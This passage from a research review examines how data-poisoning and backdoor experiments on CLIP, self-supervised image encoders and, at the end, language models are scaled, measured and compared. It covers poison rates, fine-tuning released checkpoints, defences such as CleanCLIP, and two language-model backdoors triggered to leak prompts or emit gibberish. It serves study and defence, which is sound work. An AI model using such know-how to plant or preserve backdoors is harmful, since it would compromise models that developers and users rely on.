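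Researchers should then test the calibration on settings they didn't use to fit it, because more runs of the same settings wouldn't show whether the relationship holds elsewhere. With the 96 models, they could fit it on two poison counts and predict the success rate at the third. Before applying it to the placement experiment, they would also need to measure some success rates directly for randomly placed patches, since all 96 models had the patch in the corner. The relationship may also differ between laboratories. Huang and colleagues, who follow the same setup, describe the success rate at 0.01% poisoning as "almost perfect", while the original figure is 50%.

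Finally, researchers need to state the proxy's error in percentage points of success rate. A difference of 0.5 in the z-score could mean a large change in success rate near the boundary between two labels and none far from it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that when graded scores replace right-or-wrong answers, researchers have to measure the spread of each metric separately and set the acceptable margin in that metric's units. With 32 models per setting, a measured success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 17 points either way, so a calibration that seems more accurate than that may only seem so by chance.

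A better continuous score for zero-shot classification would include the attacker's label. Let $g(y)$ be the text embedding for class $y$, and $y'$ the attacker's class. For each triggered image we can compute the margin

$$m(x) = \langle f(x \oplus b),\, g(y')\rangle - \max_{y \neq y'}\,\langle f(x \oplus b),\, g(y)\rangle$$

which is positive exactly when the classifier gives the attacker's label. It would still distinguish between attacks that always work, and a single failure couldn't distort the average as badly as it did with the rank of the label. A positive average can still hide images on which the attack fails, so the margin should accompany the success rate and not replace it.

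For each of the eight models in a setting, a paper could report the z-score alongside the share of triggered images to which each classifier assigns the attacker's label. This would add almost nothing to the cost of training, and readers could check for themselves how well the z-score works as a proxy.

When the true outcome is much more expensive than the proxy, there is a way to use both without trusting the proxy completely. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) combines an automatic score for a language system's outputs with a smaller number of human ratings. With $n$ human ratings $y_i$ and automatic scores $g_i$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all outputs, the estimate is

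$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - \hat\alpha\,g_i\bigr)$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the estimated covariance between rating and score. If the rated outputs happen to have unusually high automatic scores, the correction lowers the average accordingly. A useless score makes $\hat\alpha$ roughly zero and does little harm. A score with correlation $\rho$ to the true outcome reduces the variance by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the number of expensive measurements.

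The z-score can't serve as the low-compute proxy in this estimate, because calculating it takes a full pretraining run, just as measuring a backdoor's success directly does. The proxy would have to come from a training run that uses less compute.

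## Smaller datasets and smaller models as stand-ins for the full run

Training time for CLIP grows roughly in proportion to the number of image-caption pairs, so a run on 50,000 pairs should take about a sixtieth of the compute of a run on all 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, or less than two GPU-hours. Carlini and Terzis didn't have the compute to train on anything larger than their main setup, so they used smaller runs to look for trends in how dataset size and model size affect a backdoor. For each setting they trained eight models and measured the backdoor z-score, which shows how similar the encoder's embeddings of triggered images are to each other.

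### Shrinking the dataset

They added 75 or 300 poisoned images, all with the patch in the same corner, to datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 300 poisons, the score stayed almost constant across all dataset sizes. With 75, it was equally high for datasets of up to a million pairs but lower at two and three million. A researcher who tested 75 poisons on a million pairs, the size of the RoCLIP training set, would have overestimated how well the attack works on a dataset only three times as large.

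Carlini and Terzis suggest that once a training set contains enough poisoned examples, enlarging it does not weaken the attack.

| Training pairs | Rate with 75 poisons | Score | Rate with 300 poisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15% | high | 0.6% | high |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | high | 0.03% | high |
| 2 million | 0.00375% | lower | 0.015% | high |
| 3 million | 0.0025% | lower | 0.01% | high |

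Every setting with a high score has a poison rate of at least 0.0075%, and both settings with a lower score have a rate below 0.004%. So the results fit a rule in which only the rate matters, with a cut-off around 0.005%, but they also fit one in which the number of poisons needed grows slowly with the dataset. They don't fit the simplest version of the count theory, in which 75 poisons work equally well at any size. A run with 300 poisons in 10 million pairs, a rate of 0.003%, would help to separate the two rules that fit, because the attack should be weaker if only the rate matters.

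The flat line for 300 poisons is also consistent with a success rate that rises as the dataset shrinks. In the earlier example with a poison rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded only half the time, but the z-score was already about 5 out of a possible 6.6. The success rate could therefore climb from 50% to nearly 100% with little change in the score. Carlini and Terzis report no success rates for the smaller datasets.

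### Holding the count fixed or holding the rate fixed

Suppose we want to know how well 300 poisons work in a dataset of 3 million pairs, but can only afford to train on 50,000. Keeping all 300 poisons raises the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 0.6%, while keeping the rate at 0.01% means planting only five.

Neither choice reproduces the conditions of the full run. Over 30 epochs, 300 poisons appear 9,000 times in total, whatever the size of the dataset. But with batches of 1,024 pairs, the small run has about six poisons in every batch, while the full run has about one in every ten batches. The model in the full run therefore trains on many more clean pairs between poisons, which may weaken what it learned from them. With five poisons in 50,000 pairs, the batches have the same proportion of poisons as the full run, but the model sees only five different poisoned images. That may be too few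 for it to learn that the patch is what they have in common.

A simple formula covers both rules and everything in between. If $n_s$ poisons are just enough in a small dataset of $N_s$ pairs, let the number needed in a full dataset of $N$ pairs be

$$n = n_s\left(\frac{N}{N_s}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Success depends only on the number of poisons if $\gamma = 0$ and only on their share of the dataset if $\gamma = 1$. Say 75 poisons are just enough in 50,000 pairs. For a dataset of 400 million pairs, the attacker would need 75 poisons if $\gamma = 0$, about 6,700 if $\gamma = 0.5$ and 600,000 if $\gamma = 1$. The small run alone can't show which value is right. To estimate $\gamma$, researchers have to choose a success rate and find the number of poisons that produces it at each of two or more dataset sizes. They should choose a middling rate, because a change in difficulty doesn't show at 0% or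 100%.

Yao and colleagues held the poison rate fixed for their text-based attacks and enlarged the dataset, using both Conceptual Captions and YFCC. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisons, then levelled off. If only the rate mattered, success would have stayed flat, so the rise is evidence that $\gamma$ is below 1. It isn't evidence that $\gamma$ is 0, because at a fixed poison rate success would rise with dataset size for any value below 1. They present the result as curves and see it as support for the view that the number of poisons drives the attack.

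However, at a fixed number of epochs, a larger dataset also means more training steps and a more accurate model, and either could make the attack easier. The 32-model experiments also provide weak evidence for the opposite trend, since targeted poisoning at the same rate succeeded less often on YFCC than on the smaller Conceptual Captions.

The content of the dataset matters as well as its size. On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, Yao and colleagues needed 50 to 75 poisoned pairs for a text trigger to bring the attacker's images into the top five or ten search results more than 80% of the time. On a million pairs from YFCC, they needed up to 250. They suspect that YFCC's noisier captions make the false association harder to learn. A random subset of the full dataset is therefore a better stand-in than a different, smaller dataset.

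Some evidence against a pure count rule comes from encoders trained on images without captions. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a patch on pictures of Rottweilers, then measured the share of other patched images that the trained model classified as Rottweilers. With about 650 poisons in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 images, the share was 9.3%. In the full ImageNet, which has ten times as many images, the share fell to 2.0% despite doubling the poisons to about 1,300.

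Part of that drop must come from the larger number of classes, because the full ImageNet has many other dog breeds and the model assigned many patched images to them. Saha and colleagues expected that a few hundred poisons might be enough even in a much larger dataset. Experiments on language models, covered later, also found that the number of poisons needed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. For contrastive models, $\gamma$ is still unknown, and it may differ between targeted poisoning and backdoors.

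### Smaller models and shorter runs

Carlini and Terzis also shrank the model. With 1 million parameters, the backdoor never worked. With 5 million, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. So a researcher who used only the smallest model to save compute would have concluded that the attack doesn't work.

The 5-million-parameter model shows why an average can mislead. If four of its eight runs scored 5.4 and four scored 0.3, the mean would be 2.85, a score none of them had. A developer would get either a strong backdoor or almost none. A band of one standard deviation, from 0.1 to 5.6, would show that the runs differ widely but not that they fall into two groups.

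The median is no better, because one or two more successes could move it across almost the whole scale. It would be 0.3 if three of the eight runs succeeded and 5.4 if five did. Plotting all eight scores and reporting the number of successes with its interval is clearer.

The same doubt applies to averages from the larger model. With 75 poisons in 3 million pairs, the mean z-score was 2.5. Eight models scoring 2.5 each would produce that mean, but three or four successes at 5.4 and the rest at 0.3 would produce roughly the same one. In the first case, adding poisons would strengthen a backdoor that every model already has, while in the second it would raise the probability that a backdoor forms at all. Even the consistent scores at 30 million parameters don't rule out failures, because eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% (one-sided, at 95% confidence).

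In these tests, shrinking the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed made the attack look stronger, and shrinking the model made it look weaker. The two errors may not cancel if a researcher shrinks both.

Shorter training is a third way to save compute. Yao and colleagues tracked their attacks over ten epochs on Conceptual Captions, and the success rate of targeted poisoning reached 50% by the second epoch and later 95.83%. Stopping at the second epoch would have saved four fifths of the compute but missed nearly half of the successes. The 50% figure also slightly overstates what a complete two-epoch run would show, because the learning rate would fall much sooner in that run.

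### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-100

Many researchers develop attacks on CIFAR-10 because its images are only 32 × 32 pixels. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (May 2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues tested six published backdoors on CIFAR-10, then four of them on ImageNet-100 with 224 × 224 images. They trained encoders on images alone, using SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, which all teach an encoder to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar embeddings. They left out attacks on CLIP, reasoning that an attacker who writes captions comes close to controlling the labels.

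On CIFAR-10, with trucks as the target class and a poison rate of 1%, attack success rates varied widely. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder did no better than the 10% expected by chance. SSL-Backdoor, the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, succeeded 13% to 39% of the time. CTRL, which adds a faint pattern at chosen frequencies, succeeded 98% of the time with SimCLR but only at chance level with MoCo v2. The newer attacks BLTO and Noisy Alignment succeeded at least 88% of the time with all four training methods.

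On ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL almost completely failed, and BLTO's success rate fell by about ten percentage points. Noisy Alignment's success rate stayed close to 100% with three methods and was about 85% with MoCo v2. The ranking of the attacks therefore changed with the dataset. Under SimCLR, CTRL had a higher success rate than BLTO on CIFAR-10 (97.9% against 90.8%) but a much lower one on ImageNet-100.

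The settings differ too much from the original ones to call this a failure to replicate. Dai and colleagues note that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder assume a target class that is absent from the pretraining data, whereas a tenth of CIFAR-10 consists of trucks. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), which introduced CTRL, Li, Pang and colleagues had already found PoisonedEncoder at chance level on CIFAR-10. They pointed out that it targets particular inputs, so there is little reason to expect it to work on every image with a trigger.

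We can compare the figures for SSL-Backdoor and CTRL directly with earlier results. Li and colleagues reported the SSL-Backdoor results on CIFAR-10 and the CTRL results, and Saha and colleagues reported the SSL-Backdoor results on ImageNet-100.

| Attack and dataset | Earlier results | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 33% to 53% | 13% to 39% |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | 9% to 29% | near chance (1%) |
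| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 62% to 85% | 66% to 98%, but 10% with MoCo v2 |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | 20% to 39% | near chance (1%) |

Saha and colleagues reported how many patched images their models wrongly assigned to the target class. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) converts such counts into success rates by dividing by 4,950, the number of test images from the other 99 classes. The averages of 461 for MoCo v2 and 1,442 for BYOL then become 9% and 29%.

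SSL-Backdoor was therefore never a strong attack at this poison rate, and its results depended heavily on the target class. Across ten combinations of target class and trigger, the success rate ranged from 2% to 30% with MoCo v2 and from 6% to 74% with BYOL. Dai and colleagues report results for only one ImageNet-100 target class, "nautilus", which wasn't among the original ten.

Dai and colleagues probably also used a much smaller patch than Saha and colleagues, whose patch was 50 × 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure on ImageNet-100 to the patch's fixed size, because it covers a substantial part of a CIFAR-10 image but a tiny part of a larger one. Their patched ImageNet-100 images scored 0.991 against the originals on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. This is consistent with a smaller patch, since one covering 5% of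 the image would probably have lowered the score to about 0.95.

On CIFAR-10, CTRL worked at least as well as Li and colleagues had reported with all three training methods from their main tests. MoCo v2 wasn't among those methods, so its resistance is a new finding. On ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues had shrunk the images to 64 × 64 pixels, while Dai and colleagues used 224 × 224. Dai and colleagues blame the fixed pattern, which they say becomes too sparse on large images. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) trained on ImageNet-100 for 1,000 epochs and doubled the strength of the CTRL pattern for the last 300. An attacker who can only plant data couldn't change the poisons partway through training like this.

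The re-evaluation is more informative about scaling than about whether the original results were right. The trigger raises the same problem as the poison count. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.05% of an ImageNet-100 image, where it would have to grow to 35 × 35 pixels to cover the same share. Researchers can't use a small experiment to predict the result of a larger one until they have decided whether to hold the patch's size in pixels or its share of the image fixed.

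Dai and colleagues seem to have trained only one poisoned model for each combination of attack, dataset and training method, so small differences between their figures mean little. The gap between 98% and chance level for CTRL is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it could arise if some runs succeed and others fail, as happened with the 5-million-parameter CLIP model. Repeating the MoCo v2 run with a few more seeds would show whether this explains the gap.

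They also measured how much more similar triggered images are to each other than clean images are, which is the numerator of the z-score. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, this difference was larger with SSL-Backdoor (0.157) than with BLTO (0.125), yet BLTO succeeded 91% of the time and SSL-Backdoor at most 39%. This is another reason not to infer from the flat z-scores in the dataset-size test that success rates were also flat.

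### Correcting many small runs with a few full ones

If small runs give a biased answer, we can measure the bias with a few full runs and subtract it. Let $X$ be the outcome of a cheap run and $Y$ the outcome of a full run, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. We do $N$ cheap runs on random targets. We also attack $n$ further targets in pairs, once in a cheap run and once in a full run, with the same wrong label and the same captions. The estimate is the cheap average plus the average difference within pairs:

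$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}X_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - X_i)$$

Its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[X] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, so the bias of the cheap runs cancels, however large it is. Because the two sets of runs are independent, their variances add. If $X$ and $Y$ both have variance $v$ and the correlation within pairs is $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{v}{N} + \frac{2v(1-\rho)}{n}$$

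For a success rate of 40%, $v = 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. With 200 small runs, eight pairs and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is $0.0012 + 0.0120 = 0.0132$ and the standard error is 11.5 percentage points. Eight full runs alone would give a standard error of 17.3 points, and about 18 would be needed to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

The gain depends almost entirely on the correlation. When it is below 0.5, $2(1-\rho)$ is greater than 1, and subtracting the cheap outcome adds more noise than it removes. We can limit the damage by giving the correction a weight $\alpha$:

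$$\hat\mu_\alpha = \bar Y_n - \alpha\,(\bar X_n - \bar X_N)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar X_n$ are averages over the pairs, and $\bar X_N$ is the average over the separate cheap runs. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the estimate above, and setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves out the cheap runs. When the variances are equal, the best $\alpha$ is $\rho N/(N+n)$.

| Correlation within pairs | Standard error, $\alpha = 1$ | Standard error, best $\alpha$ |
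|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.5 points | 8.1 points |
| 0.8 | 11.5 points | 10.7 points |
| 0.5 | 17.7 points | 15.1 points |
| 0.3 | 20.8 points | 16.6 points |
| 0 | 24.7 points | 17.3 points |

The last column assumes we know the best weight, but eight pairs are too few to estimate it well. It would be better to fix the weight in advance or take it from an earlier study.

Statisticians have long used both forms. Survey researchers call the unweighted form a difference estimator, and researchers in computer simulation call the weighted form the method of control variates. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* applied the weighted form to human ratings and automatic scores. None of the poisoning experiments discussed so far combines smaller and full runs in this way. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP at several dataset sizes, but they compared the averages and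 didn't use one size to correct another.

A correlation of 0.8 between a small run and a full run is probably too much to expect. If targets account for half the variance in outcomes, the working figure from the small image classifiers, two full runs on the same target have a correlation of only 0.5. A small run is unlikely to predict a full run better than another full run would. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger and label, paired runs have even less in common, and their correlation could be close to zero.

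We can reduce the chance variation in the small-run results by attacking each paired target in ten small runs and using the average. If every target were equally vulnerable at both sizes, the standard error would fall from 17.7 points to 13.3. Getting the same precision from full runs alone would take about 14 of them, or roughly 1,360 GPU-hours. The eight full runs and 280 small runs on 50,000 pairs would take about 1,270 GPU-hours, so the saving is small.

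Even with a correlation of 0.8, the unweighted estimate saves compute only if a small run uses less than about 11% of the compute of a full run. Runs on a million pairs use a third, so they would use more compute than they save, however we divided the budget.

Eight pairs may also give a false sense of precision. If both kinds of run succeed 40% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, a pair disagrees 9.6% of the time, so all eight pairs agree in about 45% of experiments. The estimated correction and its apparent standard error are then both zero, although eight agreeing pairs are consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as 31%.

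The correction works best when the small and full runs have similar success rates. Suppose poisoning succeeds in 80% of small runs, because the poisons make up a larger share of a small dataset, but in only 40% of full runs. Even if every target successfully attacked in a full run is also successfully attacked in its paired small run, the differences within pairs have a variance of 0.24, the same as the full outcomes, so the small runs don't make the estimate more precise. A researcher who plans to use the correction should therefore choose the poison count for the small runs by trial, so that poisoning succeeds about as often as in the full runs, even if neither the number of poisons nor their share of the dataset matches the full run.

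## Fine-tuning a released CLIP model in place of pretraining

Researchers can also skip pretraining. OpenAI has published the weights of several CLIP models, so anyone can download one and fine-tune it, which means training it a little longer, on data that contain the poisons. *CleanCLIP* used this method and also pretrained poisoned models from scratch, with the same kind of trigger and the same label, so we can compare the two methods.

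### Pretraining and fine-tuning in one study

For the pretraining experiment, *CleanCLIP* trained three models on Conceptual Captions, with 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned images among the 3 million pairs. Each poisoned image had a 16 × 16 patch of random noise at a random position and a caption such as "a photo of a banana". *CleanCLIP* then put the patch on ImageNet test images and counted how many the zero-shot classifier labelled "banana", leaving out images of real bananas.

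| Poisoned images | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.0025% | 95.26% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 98.1% |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.94% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 99.26%, but the table's 99.94% is probably right, because it also appears in several other tables for 1,500 poisons. Each row comes from one model, so the percentages are shares of test images, not of training runs.

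The team started with OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs. They trained it for five more passes over 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned. The backdoor then worked on 94.58% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, too little for most users to notice.

Fine-tuning for five passes over 500,000 pairs means training on 2.5 million pairs, compared with 192 million for one of the team's full pretraining runs. At the speed of the 32-model experiment, this would take about 3 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning also produces a more realistic model, since the team's pretrained models classified only about 19% of ImageNet images correctly. Pretraining a poisoned model as good as OpenAI's would take far more compute, because even one pass over 400 million pairs is 160 times as much training as the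 fine-tuning run.

The team also pretrained a model from scratch on 500,000 pairs with 1,500 poisons, the same count and rate as in fine-tuning, so the two methods can be compared directly. The backdoor worked on 99.73% of images, only five percentage points more than after fine-tuning. But 1,500 poisons are enough for near-total success with either method, so this comparison can't show whether the methods would also agree at 20 or 50 poisons, where the backdoor might work with one and fail with the other.

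### What changes when the model is already trained

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | OpenAI's CLIP |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
| Passes through the data | 64 | 5 |
| Poisons | 75 to 1,500 in 3 million | 1,500 in 500,000 |
| One poison in every | 2,000 to 40,000 pairs | 333 pairs |

The learning rate is 500 times lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining, and the model trains on each poison 5 times instead of 64. Both differences should make the attack harder.

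The higher poison rate should make the attack easier in fine-tuning. The rate is 0.3%, which is 30 times that of the pretraining run with 300 poisons. In a 400-million-pair dataset, an attacker would need 1.2 million poisoned pairs to reach 0.3%, and 1,500 poisons would be a rate of 0.000375%, so the fine-tuning run is not a small-scale version of either attack.

The existing embedding space could help or hinder the attacker. A model that starts from random weights has to learn to place pictures of bananas near the word "banana" while it learns about the patch. OpenAI's model already does this, so the poisons only have to move patched images there. But the model also places a photograph of a truck near the word "truck", and the patch has to override that.

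Finally, one in every 333 fine-tuning pairs is poisoned until training stops, so the model never trains on a long stretch of clean data that might weaken the backdoor.

### Three hundred poisons: 50% or 98%?

We can judge fine-tuning as a substitute by whether it reproduces the results of pretraining, but the pretraining studies disagree. With 300 poisoned images in Conceptual Captions, Carlini and Terzis found a success rate of about 50%, while *CleanCLIP* reports 98.1%.

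Part of the gap could be because the studies counted different things. The 50% comes from 32 models and is probably the share of models in which the attack worked, while the 98.1% is the share of images on which it worked in one model. If a backdoor takes hold completely in half of all runs and not at all in the rest, half the runs would give a figure like 98.1%.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for the result with 75 poisons. When Carlini and Terzis placed 75 patches at random positions, the average z-score over eight models was almost zero, so probably none of the eight had a working backdoor. *CleanCLIP* also used random positions, and its only model with 75 poisons gave the attacker's label to 95.26% of triggered images. If the true success rate were the same in both studies, and only one of the nine models succeeded, the chance of it being the *CleanCLIP* model would be one in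 nine. The result at 300 poisons had an even chance, so the probability of both results is about 6%. Luck remains possible, but the set-ups also differ a good deal.

| | Carlini and Terzis | *CleanCLIP* |
|---|---|---|
| Models with 300 poisons | 32 | 1 |
| Position of the patch | upper left corner | random |
| Passes through the data | 30 | 64 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Updates to the weights | about 88,000 | 1.5 million |

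Longer training seems the most likely cause. The *CleanCLIP* model was trained on each poison about twice as many times, with 17 times as many weight updates, and Yang and colleagues say that longer training makes a model easier to poison. Researchers could check this by repeating the run with 30 passes and batches of 1,024, which would take about 100 GPU-hours per model. Testing the existing run after 30 of its 64 passes would be a poorer check, because the learning rate would still be high.

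The position of the patch can't explain the gap. In Carlini and Terzis's test with fewer than about 300 poisons, random positions worked worse than the corner, so random placement would put *CleanCLIP* at a disadvantage. The pattern inside the patch might matter, but testing that would take new runs.

The captions might matter too. The zero-shot classifier describes its classes with wording like "A photo of a banana", so the poisons may have trained the model on almost the same sentence that the test uses. A linear probe doesn't use captions, and on the model with 1,500 poisons it still gave the attacker's label to 89.81% of triggered images, so matching captions can't be the main reason for success at that count. Running the same probe on the model with 300 poisons would need no further pretraining.

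"Banana" may also be an easy label to attack. In Saha and colleagues' experiments on encoders trained without captions, success varied widely with the label and trigger. A few runs with randomly chosen labels would show whether success varies as much on CLIP.

Training more models would be a simple check, but it would take a lot of compute. One run with the *CleanCLIP* recipe would take about 210 GPU-hours at the speed of the 32-model experiment. If five more runs all produced a working backdoor, we could rule out a true success rate of 50% for that recipe, since five successes in a row would have a 3% probability at that rate.

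### The same recipe in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still fine-tune a released CLIP model instead of pretraining one, often with the same dataset and number of poisons. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the suspect model on triggered examples, treating the resulting change in the weights as the direction of the backdoor, and subtracting a multiple of it from the original weights. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) designed the attack in *BadCLIP++* to survive such defences.

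For their main experiments on image-caption data, both teams fine-tuned released CLIP models on 500,000 Conceptual Captions pairs with 1,500 poisons and "banana" as the label. Both also tested a plain patch backdoor, so we can compare their results with the earlier result. The models whose names begin with ViT use a different image encoder, the vision transformer, and ViT-L/14 is the larger of the two.

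| Study | Model | Passes | Success of the patch | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CleanCLIP* | ResNet-50 | 5 | 94.58% | one |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 10 | 84.48% | one figure, no spread |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 10 | 99.93% | one figure, no spread |
| Liang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.00% | one figure, no spread |

Xiang and colleagues also started from OpenAI's weights when they reproduced published attacks in 2026. Some researchers still pretrain, including Yao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who both trained on a million pairs for their 2025 papers. These papers are too few to show what share of the field uses each method.

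Abdelraheem and colleagues do report repeats for a smaller experiment, in which they fine-tuned only the image encoder on labelled images and poisoned 3% of them. Over four seeds, the patch backdoor's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.57 percentage points, depending on the dataset. These figures are a poor guide to the variation in pretraining, because the success rates were all above 91%, which left little room to vary, and all the runs started from the same released weights. In pretraining, the initial weights also differ between runs, and more fine-tuning seeds would not measure the effect of that difference. Starting from several independently trained checkpoints would help, though each model would still be poisoned only after it had learned its embedding space.

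A team has little reason to report only one fine-tuning run, because thirty-two runs of five passes each would take about 90 GPU-hours, less than pretraining a single CLIP model on Conceptual Captions. The team could use a new seed, label and selection of images to poison for each run, and publish an interval for the success rate.

### How well the backdoor lasts

We can roughly test the concern about clean training because all three studies trained backdoored models further on clean pairs. They used CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss in one test and the CleanCLIP defence in another. CleanCLIP adds a second loss that compares each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself.

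| Patch backdoor | Before | After ordinary clean training | After the CleanCLIP defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, ResNet-50 (*CleanCLIP*) | 99.94% | 99.8% | 10.46% |
| Fine-tuned, ViT-B/32 (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | 84.48% | 13.72% | 4.11% |
| Fine-tuned, ViT-L/14 (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | 99.93% | 58.04% | 1.38% |
| Fine-tuned, ResNet-50 (Liang and colleagues) | 97.00% | 64.52% | 17.13% |

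Ordinary clean training hardly affected the backdoor implanted during pretraining, but it weakened all three implanted during fine-tuning. The learning rate may explain the difference. Abdelraheem and colleagues followed the *CleanCLIP* settings for clean training, with 100,000 pairs, ten passes and a learning rate of 0.00001. That is ten times the rate they used to implant their backdoor, but a fiftieth of the rate used in pretraining. Clean training also changed the rest of their model much more than the rest of the pretrained model. The accuracy of their ViT-B/32 fell from 61.69% to 51.41%, while the pretrained model lost about half a point.

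The models and datasets differ, and each row comes from a single backdoored model, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the result for the one model backdoored during pretraining suggests that ordinary clean training is a weaker defence than it appears from fine-tuned backdoors alone, where it seems fairly good. The CleanCLIP defence greatly reduced the backdoor in every row, whether the backdoor came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

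The difference is even larger under a linear probe, but harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues' fine-tuned patch backdoor worked on only 0.19% of images, compared with 89.81% for the pretrained one in *CleanCLIP*. However, Xiang and colleagues found a 100% success rate with a classifier on frozen features, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference.

### Which claims the substitute supports

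Fine-tuning experiments are direct evidence that an attacker can compromise a released checkpoint. The attacker downloads the model, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and uploads the result under a plausible name. One successful run is enough to establish this threat. The success rate over runs hardly matters, because the attacker can test the model before publishing it and try again if the backdoor is weak.

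They are also direct evidence about a developer who fine-tunes a released model on web data. The success rate does matter in this case, because the attacker gets one attempt and doesn't control the training. The result applies to the poison rate within the fine-tuning set, and 0.3% may be realistic if that set is small and comes from few sources.

A removal method that works on these checkpoints works against the first kind of attacker, who publishes a compromised model. This is the threat that Abdelraheem and colleagues define, and their experiments fit it. With triggered examples available, their method reduced the patch backdoor's success rate to 0.38% on ViT-B/32 and 0.14% on ViT-L/14. Whether it would do as well on a backdoor from pretraining is unknown. The method relies on the backdoor occupying its own direction in the weights, and the backdoor might be less separate in a model that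 learned the patch alongside everything else.

Fine-tuning experiments can't measure how often poisoned web data would succeed in pretraining. Liang and colleagues include this threat in their description of the attacker and conclude that poisoned pretraining data remain a potential danger. They may be right, but their experiments begin after pretraining has finished. Their full attack also adds terms to the training loss, which someone who only plants data can't do. Without those terms, the attack's success rate after the CleanCLIP defence was 81.13% instead of 99.98%.

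Fine-tuning a released model can also give a misleading picture of defences meant for pretraining. RoCLIP stopped a patch backdoor completely in its original pretraining experiment, but Liang and colleagues report that one still succeeded against it 91.06% of the time. Their model had an accuracy of 57.90%, which is out of reach for a model trained from scratch on 500,000 pairs, so they must have applied RoCLIP while fine-tuning the released model. They also report that SafeCLIP stops nearly every attack but leaves an accuracy of only 15% to 20%, and they blame the defence for the loss. However, CLIP trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions reaches only about 20% even without a defence. If they ran SafeCLIP from random weights, as its inventors intended, most of the lost accuracy would come from giving up OpenAI's pretraining.

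## Ten experiments in one language-model run: testing whether they disturb each other

Putting several experiments into one pretraining run saves compute without shortening the training or starting from someone else's model. But the experiments might interfere with each other, and the studies that poisoned sixteen or twenty images in one CLIP run didn't test for this. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) tested for interference among ten experiments run at once in a single language model.

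### One model, ten changes to its data

Bordt and Pawelczyk's main model has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They made it by rerunning the training of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with public training data and code. They kept the original's initial weights and data order, and changed 1.8% of the tokens for their experiments. Training took 15 days on eight GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, so ten separate runs would have taken about 28,800 GPU-hours.

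The experiments have little in common. One trains the model on text about invented entities and later tests it with questions about them. Others add school-level maths problems or the answers to benchmark questions to the training data, or insert marked strings to measure how much private text a model leaks. Another plants two backdoors. Five of the ten repeat earlier work, and two only add data for later research and have no reported results.

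The ten experiments hardly changed the model's general ability. Its accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions that no experiment had touched was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original model. This result gives little evidence about whether the experiments interfered with each other. A backdoor is meant to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so one backdoor could weaken another without affecting benchmark accuracy.

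Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same modified data. One backdoor that they tracked across sizes still worked in the smallest model, but the maths training failed there even on the simplest problems. A small model can therefore substitute for a larger one in some experiments from a shared run but not in others.

### What "replicated" means for the two backdoors

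The first backdoor makes the model repeat the user's prompt, and the second makes it produce gibberish. Each has its own trigger. The poisons for the first made up 0.1% of the training data and those for the second 0.01%. An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), trained a separate model for each attack.

Both backdoors worked in the shared run. The triggers significantly increased prompt leaks and gibberish in the poisoned model but not in the original. Without a trigger, the two models behaved alike.

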